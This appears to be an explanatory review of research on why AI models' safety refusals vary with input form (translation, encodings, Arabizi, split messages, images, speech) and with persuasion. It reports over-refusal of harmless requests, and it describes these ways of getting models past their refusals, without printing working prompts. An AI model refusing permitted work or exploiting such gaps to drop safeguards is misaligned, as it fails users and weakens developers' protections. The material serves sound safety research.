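# Why AI models can read an unusual input and still fail to apply their safeguards to it

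## What does it mean for a model's safety to depend on the form of its input?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a request and writes a response. Its safety depends on the form of its input when changing only the form of a request changes whether the model refuses or helps. An input form is a way of representing a request. The same request can be typed in English, spoken, shown in a picture of a written page, written in a less common language or encoded by replacing letters with other symbols. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud. They usually test these refusals with plain-language prompts, which are requests typed as ordinary text in a widely used language, most often English.

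Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, tested models that take images and text together and answer in text. They used 1,319 harmless questions worded so that they sound risky, such as how to create a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. They sent each question once as text alone and once with a plain white image, which carried no information and which none of the questions mentioned. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with downloadable weights, refused 40.0% of the questions as text and 74.1% with the image, so it must have answered at least a third of them as text but refused them with the image. The image had the opposite effect on other models. A variant of LLaVA-1.5, another open model, refused 61.8% of 655 harmful requests as text and only 29.3% with the white image.

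### How a model comes to read and to refuse

Models acquire their abilities and their refusals at different stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as the stage at which developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of pictures, text or audio. Most of a model's reading competence, its ability to recover what an input says or asks, comes from pretraining. Developers then refine the model in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on selected examples, which is called instruction tuning when the examples pair instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward or penalize outputs according to people's preferences. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, so that the model learns to refuse them or handle them with care, but it can miss input forms that the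 model learned to read in pretraining. Researchers call this failure mismatched generalization.

Some safeguards sit outside the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface and other components, and such a system may include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. These filters can account for a large share of what looks like the model's caution. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to Anthropic's Opus 5. The model itself refused 790, and a separate classifier stopped another 794 before or during generation. A single refusal rate for the product would combine these counts, although a filter and a model may not cover the same forms of input. For instance, a text-only filter cannot examine a spoken request until something transcribes it.

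A model turns every input into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Text first breaks into tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. For images, *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision encoder that turns the picture into vectors and a trained connector that maps those vectors into the space the language model already uses for text. The image inputs in the white-image experiments took up 194 to 4,160 token positions, depending on the model and on the size and number of images. Speech models commonly use an audio encoder in the same role. A request in another language or in an encoding is still text, so it needs no vision or audio encoder, but it breaks into different tokens.

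A model can represent text and images in a shared space and still represent the same content differently in each form. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on identical information presented as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None of the models reasoned consistently across the three, even after the researchers controlled for errors in reading the text off the image. Models tended to be more consistent when their internal representations of the text and image versions were more similar. Because the experiment did not concern safety, the results suggest that inconsistent refusals are one case of a more general inconsistency across input forms.

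### Understanding the request and responding safely

When a harmful request comes in an unusual form, a tester needs to know whether the model understood it and whether the response was safe. Recording only whether the model refused doesn't reliably answer either question. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) sorts responses to harmful requests into four outcomes.

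| Outcome | Did the model understand the request? | What the response contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response | Yes, or presumed so | A refusal, a safety explanation or a redirection, with no usable help |
| Harmful compliance | Yes | Usable help with the request, even if a warning comes first |
| Comprehension failure | No | An answer to some other task, or a complaint that a legible input is illegible |
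| Indeterminate | Unclear | Empty, garbled or incomplete text |

The weak point is the word "presumed" in the first row. A model might write a one-line refusal because it understood the request and declined it, because it recognised a single alarming word, or because it declines nearly everything in an unfamiliar form. Maddula counts short refusals as safe because no help reached the user, and acknowledges that they do not show whether the model recovered the full meaning. That rule is sensible for recording what happened in deployment, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the model will do with the next request in the same form.

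A high total of apparently safe answers can include many that are not genuine refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from four modestly sized open models, none of which contained harmful help. An automated classifier labelled 40.0% of the answers genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language involved or failed to produce a usable answer.

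The same confusion can make an encoding look like a safety improvement. Maddula tested five small open models on 300 harmful requests. In plain text, 22.87% of the responses were harmful compliance, most of them from one model, Mistral 7B. When the requests were encoded, harmful compliance fell to 0.13%, while comprehension failures rose from 0.27% to 65.60%. Of the 343 responses that had given harmful help in plain text, 299 became comprehension failures and only 34 became safe responses. Given an encoded request about attacking a database, for example, Mistral 7B replied with a recipe for tomato sauce. The comprehension-failure rate may be somewhat too high, because the automated judge applied that label more often than the human annotator did, but the rise is far too large for this to explain.

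Testers can also make the opposite mistake of treating every missing refusal as harmful compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, compared harmful requests in Arabic script with the same requests in Arabizi, the informal spelling of Arabic in Latin letters. Averaged over ten open models, refusals fell from 93.2% in Arabic script to 25.4% in Arabizi, but 64.2% of the Arabizi responses were off topic and only 5.0% addressed the request. Across all 12,000 responses in the study, which also covered Hindi and English, only 1.0% contained specific and usable harmful content. Those responses were capped at 96 tokens, but in a check with longer responses the figure still did not exceed 4.0% for any combination of model and rewritten form. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) also warns that, for prompts with translated parts, a drop in refusals caused by failure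 to parse a request is not in itself a rise in harmful compliance.

A model can "understand" a request in the sense that it can identify the meaning when asked, or in the sense that it uses the meaning when it answers. Bin Safi also showed each model a rewritten request beside four candidate meanings and read off the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The model wrote no response, so it could not refuse. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for Arabizi requests 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. With the candidates in English, which rules out matching by sound or spelling, it was right 56.5% of the time. When given the same requests as ordinary prompts, it refused 5% of them, compared with 94% when they were in Arabic script. The model could often recover the meaning when a question called for it, but then answered as though it had not. A test that asks a model for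 the meaning therefore gives an upper estimate of how much it understands while answering.

With harmless requests, models can make the opposite error, over-refusal, which is refusing a request that deserves an answer. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested nine models that accept audio, and two of them, SALMoNN and Flamingo, refused 61.8% and 35.0% of harmless spoken requests. Such a model will do well on a test that includes only harmful speech, for reasons that have little to do with recognising harm. A model's refusal threshold is how strongly a request must register as harmful before the model refuses it. If a new input form lowers this threshold, the model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, and a tester who tries only harmful ones will record the change as an improvement.

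### Safety across equivalent inputs

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, offer a formal definition of what it would take for safety not to depend on form. Start with two sets of potentially harmful inputs and a linking M that pairs each input in one set with exactly one input in the other. The linking is structural if the two members of every pair, x and y, are semantically equivalent. Equivalence has two conditions:

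1. x and y convey the same core meaning. Either a clearly specified transformation such as translation connects them, or a model that measures similarity of meaning scores them as close enough.
2. x and y are equally harmful. If I(x) is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one, then I(x) = I(y).

A matched pair consists of the same request in two input forms. A system is M-link safe if, for every matched pair, a safe response to one member guarantees a safe response to the other. The coverage of a system's safeguards is the set of input forms on which they work as well as they do on plain-language prompts.

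One such link connects a harmful instruction sent in one message to the same text split over several. Broomfield and colleagues found that, of the attacks that succeeded against Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% succeeded only in the split version and 8.3% only in the single message. These attacks violate the guarantee. The remaining half succeeded both ways and don't count as violations, because the guarantee applies only when at least one response in the pair is safe. A model that helped with every harmful request in every form would therefore be M-link safe, as would one that refused everything. Because the property measures consistency, it is informative about safety only if the model also has a good record on plain-language prompts and has been checked on harmless ones.

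Translation makes a second link. Given harmful requests as text, GPT-4o produced harmful answers to 10% of those in English and 24% of those in Welsh, the latter with a standard error of six points. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rates were 2% and 0%. These figures, from 2024 models, serve only to illustrate the definition. GPT-4o appears to break the link and Gemini to keep it, but Gemini's 0% is ambiguous because the scoring gives 0 both to a refusal and to a failure to decode the request. The models tested properly understood only 44.82% of text instructions in Welsh and Tamil, and a model can satisfy the definition on a form it cannot read. Broomfield and colleagues also tried rewriting inputs as plain English before checking them, which requires a model that can read the original.

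It is harder to show that two requests are equivalent when one of them uses a picture. A written request that names a dangerous object has roughly the same intent as one that points to a photograph of it. But the photograph also shows a specific object and setting, and the typed part no longer names the object, so the two requests may differ in how explicit the harm is. To check for such differences, *MMAligner* used two other models to compare 972 text requests with their image-and-text versions. The two models found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the unsafe pairs. This suggests most of those pairs shared the same intent, though they could still differ in detail. Even the plain white image might slightly change how a request is understood, since a person could take it for a photograph that failed to upload.

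Two spoken requests can use exactly the same words and still need different answers. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a child asking a voice assistant how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Step-by-step instructions that suit an adult may endanger a child. The adult's and the child's recordings therefore fail Broomfield and colleagues' second condition for a matched pair, and a model that treats them alike is making a mistake. Wang and colleagues also asked the models directly who was speaking, to separate cues a model had missed from cues it had detected but not acted on. The leading models usually identified the cue when asked and responded well when the text stated it, yet often answered the spoken request as if the cue were absent. Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal standard for distance in meaning. Any claim that safety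 fails across forms rests on a judgement that the two inputs deserved the same response.

### Pressure without a change of form

People also get models to drop a refusal by arguing, flattering or bargaining, without changing the form of the input. In Jordan's main experiment, for example, the requests were typed English questions asking for one negative opinion about a class of institutions. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time when the question followed a larger version of the same request, which the model was meant to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Jordan also cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which classic persuasion techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 35.3% to 51.3%.

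In these cases the final question stays the same and the material around it changes, so a shift in behaviour doesn't show whether safeguards cover another way of representing the request. Broomfield and colleagues likewise exclude prompts that work by giving the model competing objectives, since these can greatly change what the input means. Splitting one message into several is a borderline case. The user's words are identical, but in a live conversation the model's own replies come between them, and Jordan's results indicate that earlier exchanges alone can change compliance substantially.

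## Why might safety training reach fewer input forms than a model can read?

The usual explanation is mismatched generalization, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed as one of two reasons why safety training fails. Applied to input forms, their argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining exposes a model to a vast range of input forms, and the model learns to read many of them.
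2. Safety training uses far fewer forms.
3. What a model learns about refusing from those few forms need not extend as far as its ability to read.
4. So some forms are readable but poorly safeguarded.

As worded, the conclusion goes further than the premises, because "need not extend" means only that a gap is possible. To show that a particular model has one, researchers must find a form that the model reads well but in which it refuses harmful requests less reliably. Wei and colleagues found that changing the form of a request could draw harmful answers from leading 2023 models that refused the plain version. However, they could not inspect those models' training data, and they described their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

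A larger model can usually read more forms of input, so if its developers do not broaden safety training to match, more forms should be readable but unprotected. A stronger model could then be less safe in some encoding than a weaker model that cannot decode it. Wei and colleagues therefore called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself. A filter built on a weaker model may likewise miss a request that only the stronger model can read. The problem may not grow with scale, though, if scale also helps refusals generalize.

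### What the two kinds of training cover

Most developers do not publish their training data, but a few, including the Allen Institute for AI, release all of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's open models. The institute pretrained them on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including text crawled from the web and academic PDFs converted to plain text. Later stages added 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then up to 100 billion more so the models could handle longer texts.

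Token counts only loosely support the first premise because they measure the volume of text rather than its variety. The model's behaviour is better evidence. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested Olmo-3.1-32B, a later member of the family, on harmful requests in 59 languages other than English. The model gave some harmful help in nearly all of them, which it could hardly have done without reading the requests.

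*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives a breakdown by category of a public dataset from Olmo 3's post-training, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a worse one. The safety category has 26,706 pairs, about a tenth of the total. Its prompts average 53.6 tokens, or about 1.4 million in total. A separate multilingual category has 6,500 pairs, about 2.5% of the total. The breakdown doesn't show how many safety prompts are in languages other than English, but the two figures suggest that few are.

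Other public safety data also lean heavily towards English. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, cite a survey by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. A dataset can also be varied without covering many input forms. *WildGuard* (2024) describes 86,759 training items that include direct and adversarially worded requests, harmless and harmful ones, and real conversations with chatbots, but these vary mostly in topic and wording. To get multilingual training data, Neuwinger and colleagues took 2,500 English requests from this collection and built versions in other languages.

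The second premise is therefore well supported for open models and public datasets. It is less certain for the leading commercial models, whose developers may train them to refuse harmful requests made in many languages, in images and in speech without publishing the data.

### Two rules that fit the same data

Even if safety training uses only English, the third premise could still be false. A model might convert every request, whatever its form, into the same internal representation of meaning and decide whether to refuse based on that. A harmful request in Welsh would then trigger the refusal the model learned in English, just as a bilingual person who learns in English not to help with fraud does not need a second lesson in Welsh. Models do share some meaning across forms internally, so this objection is serious. Whether it succeeds depends on whether refusals respond to that shared meaning.

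A toy classifier shows the problem. It sees two features of each request: m is 1 if the meaning is harmful and 0 if not, and w is 1 if the request contains alarming English words and 0 if not. It computes a score,

s = a·m + b·w,

and refuses when s is greater than ½. Suppose that all its training examples are in English, that every harmful one contains alarming words and that no harmless one does. Then m and w are always equal. Harmful examples score a + b and harmless ones score 0, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. With a = 1 and b = 0, the classifier has learned "harmful meaning". With a = 0 and b = 1, it has learned "harmful English wording". The two rules differ only on requests outside the training data.

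| Request | In the training data? | "Harmful meaning" rule | "Harmful English wording" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in English with alarming words | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmless, in English without alarming words | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| Harmful, in Welsh | No | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, in English with alarming words | No | Answers | Refuses |

A real model may learn to refuse based on a mixture of wording and meaning, and it may also recover meaning less clearly from an unfamiliar form. Let a be the weight it puts on meaning, and let r, between 0 and 1, be how strongly the harmful meaning registers in the new form. The English words are gone, so the score is a·r, and the model refuses only if a·r is greater than ½. Refusal can therefore fail because the model relied too much on wording (a is small) or because the meaning registers weakly (r is small). For example,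 if a = 0.7 and r = 0.6, the score is 0.42 and the model does not refuse. If it needs an r of only 0.4 to give a useful answer, it will help with this request even though its refusals depend mostly on meaning.

Better English data can rule out some of the bad solutions. If training includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, b can be no more than ½ and a must be at least ½. But a more flexible classifier could still learn to refuse only when the meaning is harmful and the request is in English. Only a harmful request in another language would contradict that rule, and the classifier might then learn an exception for that language alone.

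Real safety filters can also learn a shortcut when their training data allow one. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the data used to train filters that judge whether a model's response is harmful. In WildGuardMix, which *WildGuard* introduced, 10,651 of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". A filter could fit those examples by recognising the wording of a refusal instead of checking for harm. On a measure of sensitivity to such wording, one filter, WG-7B, scored 37.72%, compared with 0.71% in a control condition. These filters judged responses, not requests, so the result does not show that refusals depend on English wording.

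The same training data can also produce models with different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared 150 small models of about a billion parameters each. They used three pretraining runs for each of 25 datasets, then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 harmful requests designed to get past refusals. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the dataset also differed.

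So the data did not fully determine which requests would defeat the refusals, as the toy classifier suggests. The dataset mattered more for how often a model failed overall, explaining 49% of the variation in that rate, though with a wide margin of error. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, and the experiment varied how requests were framed, not whether they arrived as text, speech or images. The experiment supports the idea that training data leave room for several rules, but does not identify those rules.

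### How far refusals transfer between languages

The most direct test of the third premise is to teach a model to refuse in one form and measure its refusals in others. Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with languages, starting from versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Other developers had already disabled these versions' refusals by removing the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that makes refusal more or less likely. The team then used 2,889 English examples to train the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and tested them in 12 European languages.

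Safety training in English transferred well to other languages. It cut the average rate of harmful responses across the 12 languages from 59.4% to 2.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67.9% to 5.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the larger model's remaining failures were concentrated in the six languages that the researchers classed as low-resource, meaning that less training text is available in them. It still gave harmful responses to 9.1% of requests across those six languages, and the rate in Slovenian was 19.8%. When training covered all 12 languages equally, the rate across the six fell to 0.8%.

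The balanced training also used 12 times as many examples, so variety of languages may not explain the whole improvement. Quantity alone does not explain it either, because training on six high-resource languages used six times as many examples as English-only training and still left the larger model at 5.2% in the low-resource languages. The smaller model, by contrast, did better in those languages after English-only training (3.3%) than after balanced training (6.0%), although English-only training also made it much less likely to reply in the language of the question.

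Safety training also transferred better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. The smaller model gave harmful responses to 6.2% of Latvian requests after training only in English, but to 35% of English requests after training on the same number of examples in Latvian. A rule based purely on shared meaning should transfer about equally well both ways, unless the model represents meaning less clearly in one of the languages.

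These results probably overstate how well English-only training works from scratch. The original Llama models already had safety training, and removing one direction may have left other parts of that training intact. The English examples could then have reactivated those parts. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) had earlier reported successful transfer from English-only refusal training, with Llama 3 70B remaining safe in French, Spanish, German and Chinese. All four are widely used languages in which a model is likely to recover meaning well.

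Finished models differ in whether their safeguards are weaker outside English. Neuwinger and colleagues took 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and produced versions in 59 other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful help with none of the English requests and 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful help more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. It refused only 3.5% of the matching harmless requests, so its low rate did not come from refusing nearly everything. The translated requests often named different harmful items from the originals, so the comparison is not exact.

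Safety training in many languages can also protect languages that it leaves out. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages and tested them on 16 more. For Llama-3.1-8B, harmful compliance in the untrained languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, almost the same rate as in the trained ones. There were exceptions, such as Apertus-8B, a Swiss open model, whose rate in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that training only on high-resource languages brought harmful responses from Gemma-2-9B down to 1.16% on one test, but that including other languages worked better.

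A model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests can also change separately from its abilities after safety training ends. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless data in different languages. In some settings, compliance with unsafe requests rose fourfold. The changes varied across languages and did not track the models' general capabilities, so testing whether a model could still read a language would not have revealed them.

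The language studies support a modest version of the third premise, in which refusals usually transfer widely but sometimes less widely than the ability to read. They do not show whether the same is true of images or speech, which reach the model through an encoder and may be harder to connect to refusals learned from text.

### Safe behaviour across tasks

A recent theory gives a mathematical reason why safety might generalize less well than skill, though it concerns new tasks rather than new input forms. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn by imitating a teacher on some tasks and must then perform others. It compares a teacher that acts safely with one that ignores safety.

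Their proof uses a simple control problem. The state of a system at time t is a list of numbers, x(t), which changes according to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + D·w(t),

where u(t) is the agent's action, w(t) is a disturbance and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets how costly each state is, while a fixed matrix R sets the cost of actions. For each task, control theory supplies a best ordinary controller, U(Q), which minimises the expected cost under random disturbances. It also supplies a safe controller, S(Q), which minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. The agent has to learn how the right controller depends on the task.

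The researchers measured the difficulty of learning this by the Lipschitz constant, written Lip, which is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that produced it. When the constant is large, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, so examples of one task say less about the other. Their main theorem is

Lip(S) ≥ c · Lip(U), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

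Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when a single component of the system combines the strongest effects of A and B with the cheapest actions. The theorem needs three assumptions:

1. ‖A‖ is below a limit set by B and R, so the system settles quickly when left alone.
2. A, B and D are symmetric and commute with one another and with R, which allows the problem to be split into separate one-dimensional problems.
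3. In at least one of the components that determine α, A and D are both non-zero.

The factor c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than one. If B, D and R are identity matrices and A is 0.1 times the identity, α is 1 and c is about 1.67, so the safe controller is harder to learn by this measure. If A is instead 0.2 times the identity, c is about 0.83 and the theorem no longer shows which controller is harder to learn. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the assumptions did not hold.

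Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents in three settings. The first was the control problem itself, and the second was a simulated quadcopter that had to avoid dangerous areas or cope with being pushed off course. In the third, Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, learned to use customer-management software by imitating a teacher model, GPT-5.2. The safe version of the teacher would, for example, warn the user about an invalid email address. The table gives the average difference between the agent's actions and the teacher's, on a scale that varies by setting.

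| Setting | Safe teacher, training tasks | Ordinary teacher, training tasks | Safe teacher, new tasks | Ordinary teacher, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control problem | 2.16 | 1.36 | 4,018.10 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter, dangerous areas | 0.61 | 0.33 | 144.69 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter, disturbances | 0.71 | 0.33 | 194.16 | 24.81 |
| Customer-management software | 16.48 | 15.77 | 25.94 | 16.93 |

In the language-model setting, the agent imitated both teachers about equally well on training tasks, but on new tasks its error rose by more than half with the safe teacher and by about 7% with the ordinary one. These figures measure how poorly the agent copied its teacher, not how much harm it did. The study covers only imitation learning, and its theorem relies on other research to connect the Lipschitz constant with generalization.

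The result has limited bearing on input forms. The theorem concerns how sharply the safe action can change when the task changes, but changing only the form of a request leaves the right response the same. For example, a request that should be refused in English should also be refused in Welsh. If a model represented both versions identically, the theorem's difficulty would not arise. The result therefore gives some support to the general idea that a model can behave safely in training and still generalize that behavior poorly, but it does not predict that refusals will fail in a particular form.

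### When training goals conflict

Wei and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and behave safely, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. On this account, the model may detect the harm and still help because another goal outweighs the refusal. They argued that scale would not remove such conflicts, because they are built into the training objective. For example, the training method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, included terms that kept the model close to its pretrained behaviour while it learned human preferences.

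Training data can also include examples that contradict safety training, but these are unlikely to be the main reason Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful help with 13.7% of the translated HarmBench requests. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found examples in Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training data, that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and measured worse safety scores after the preference-training stage. However, such examples should weaken refusals in English as well, and Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful help with the original English requests.

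One way to tell mismatched generalization from a conflict between safety and other demands is to change only the form of a request. Under mismatched generalization, harmful compliance can rise even when the new form adds no pressure to comply. If conflict were the whole explanation, changing the form should make little difference, while adding a competing demand to a plain English request should make a large one. Encoded requests complicate the test because the tester may have to tell the model to decode the text, and that instruction might itself compete with safety. The plain version should therefore include an equally demanding harmless instruction.

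Another test is to add refusals to the safety training in the input form where safeguards are weak. If the model failed because training hadn't covered that form, harmful compliance should fall mainly in that form and related ones. If it failed because safety conflicted with another demand, harmful compliance should persist wherever that demand remains. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiment, the larger model improved most in the low-resource languages when training included them, as the coverage explanation predicts. But the extra examples could also have strengthened its general tendency to refuse, so a full test would check whether it also became better at resisting pressure in English.

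Some failures fit both explanations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that a model trained only on plainly worded requests became much better at refusing plain harmful requests but only slightly better at refusing adversarially worded ones. The adversarial wording may have been too different from the training examples, or it may have made the model's goals conflict. When the form of the input changes, how well the model reads that form helps to distinguish the two explanations. Failures caused by mismatched generalization should appear as a model becomes able to read the form, while conflicts between goals can arise even in English that it already reads well.

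The most telling evidence would be whether the model detects the harm while it is answering. If it does and still helps, another goal has probably overridden its safeguards. If it uses the content of the request without detecting the harm, its safety training has probably failed to generalize. Asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful cannot distinguish these cases, because when questioned, a model can recover a meaning that it did not use in its answer, as Bin Safi's experiment with Arabizi showed.

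## Do models refuse less when a request comes through an image?

Vision-language models usually refuse less often when the harmful part of a request is in a picture instead of the typed text. When the harmful words stay in the text and a picture is added, some models refuse less, some refuse more and others hardly change. Studies seem to disagree mainly because some moved the harmful content into the picture and others left it in the text.

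### Moving the request into the picture

*MMAligner* compared refusals on 972 matched pairs from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that gives each request in a text version and a version with a picture. In the picture version, the typed words typically refer to an object or activity without naming it, and the picture identifies it. The study tested four open models and two smaller commercial ones, GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI and Gemini-3-Flash from Google. Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each answer was a refusal, and the figures are averages of three trials.

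| Model | Harmful requests refused as text (%) | Refused with a picture (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.56 | 0.62 | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35 | 4.01 | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00 | 49.79 | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23 | 49.28 | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02 | 57.00 | 26.02 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.03 | 46.91 | 22.12 |

When requests came through images, the four open models' refusal rates fell by an average of 31.61 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini and LLaVA-1.5 had similar falls, but GPT-5.4-mini kept about two-thirds of its refusals while LLaVA-1.5 lost nearly all of them. LLaVA-NeXT answered most of the harmful requests even when they came as text, so poor coverage of images is only part of its problem.

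A model might also refuse less often because it did not understand what the picture version asked for. The researchers checked for this in two ways. First, in the comparison described earlier, two judge models found the same intent in nearly all of the unsafe pairs. But the judges' instructions describe only the typed part of the picture version. If the judges never saw the picture, they had to guess what it added to the request, so the high percentages are weaker evidence than they appear.

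In the second check, GPT-5.4-mini compared each answer that was not a refusal with the text version of the request. On average across the four open models, 61.43% of these answers fully addressed the original request, 31.00% addressed part of it and 7.07% were off topic. LLaVA-1.5 had the highest off-topic rate, at 16.10%. Even if all its off-topic answers had been refusals, it would have refused only about 17% of the picture versions, compared with 41.56% of the text versions. Failure to understand the requests therefore cannot explain most of the fall in refusals.

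The fall in refusals may overstate the rise in harmful compliance. Of the answers that LLaVA-NeXT gave instead of refusing, only 25.00% fully addressed the request, while 68.75% covered part of it or gave related but incomplete material. However, the rule for counting refusals probably made the fall look smaller than it was. GPT-4o mini, which did the counting, was told to count an answer as a refusal if it only described the picture, and only the picture versions can produce such answers.

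### Where the harmful content sits

*MMAligner*'s comparison changes two things at once, because the picture version adds an image and also takes harmful wording out of the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, varied the picture and the typed request separately. ("VLM" is short for vision-language model.) Their test, VISAFE-EVAL, starts from 472 harmful intents and combines each with three kinds of typed request:

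- the harmful request itself
- a harmless question on an unrelated subject
- a neutral request for the steps of whatever activity the picture shows

Each typed request appears under eight image conditions: no image, a blank white image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful scene, and the harmful request written inside the image in three different styles. The full set has about 11,300 inputs per model. Li and colleagues ran it on ten open models and used GPT-4o to label the refusals. The table gives averages over the ten models for five of the combinations, using the plainest of the three writing styles.

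| Typed request | Picture | Average refusal rate (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 92.6 | 79.2 to 99.6 |
| Harmful | Blank | 92.5 | 71.8 to 98.5 |
| Harmful | Harmful scene | 90.9 | 67.8 to 99.5 |
| Neutral | Harmful request in written words | 87.5 | 61.7 to 100.0 |
| Neutral | Harmful scene | 65.3 | 10.4 to 93.4 |

Adding a picture to a harmful typed request made little difference to refusals on average. When the typed request was neutral, refusals fell by about five percentage points if the image contained the harmful words, and by about 27 if only a scene conveyed the harm. Li and colleagues infer that refusal depends on how much harmful text a model can read, whether typed or in a picture. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused the neutral request 89.2% of the time when the image contained harmful words and 57.8% of the time when it showed a harmful scene.

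A scene can be less explicit than a sentence, so part of the 27-point fall could reflect a milder request rather than a gap in the safeguards. The way the requests were chosen could also exaggerate the fall. Li and colleagues kept an intent only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text. This tends to raise the refusal rate for text, because some of those refusals may have depended on the exact form of the request. But the average refusal rate barely changed when the researchers added a blank image to the same typed requests, which suggests that selection accounts for little of the fall.

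Models refused more of the unrelated harmless questions when a harmful picture came with them. Without a picture, they refused between 0.9% and 6.1% of these questions. The range rose to 3.5% to 41.6% with a harmful scene and 10.6% to 59.9% with harmful words in the picture. All of these refusals are over-refusals, since the questions were harmless and had nothing to do with the picture. A harmful picture can therefore trigger refusals, but far less reliably than a harmful typed request.

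Qwen2.5-VL-7B appears in both studies, so its results can be compared across them. In *MMAligner* its refusals fell by 32.21 points. In Li and colleagues' grid they fell by 28.6 points between the typed harmful request and the neutral request with a harmful scene:

1. With the harmful request as text alone, the model refused 90.7% of the time.
2. With a blank image added, it refused 85.2%.
3. With a harmful scene in place of the blank image, it refused 76.9%.
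4. With the same kind of scene but only the neutral typed request, it refused 62.1%.

About half of the fall, 14.8 points, came at the last step, when the harmful words were removed from the text. The harmful scene had already weakened refusals. In about half of the cases where the scene turned a refusal into an answer, the model referred to the image before complying. An ordinary photograph had no such effect, and the model refused 90.9% of the harmful typed requests shown with one. The similar totals in the two studies are encouraging, but the studies are not fully independent, because 370 of the 472 intents also came from MM-SafetyBench.

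### Dangers that only the picture reveals

Sometimes the typed words are harmless, but the picture changes what a good answer would be. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, studied harmless text paired with a picture of something dangerous, and text and pictures that are harmless separately but imply harm together. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the danger and 53.3% of the time when the model had to find it in the picture.

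The two groups of requests behind the 45-point gap may differ in topic and in how obvious the danger is, because they are not strictly matched pairs. The 53.3% matches the model's result on SIUO, a public dataset in which neither the text nor the image is harmful alone, and Xiao and colleagues do not present the 98.3% as the model's score on text versions of the same requests.

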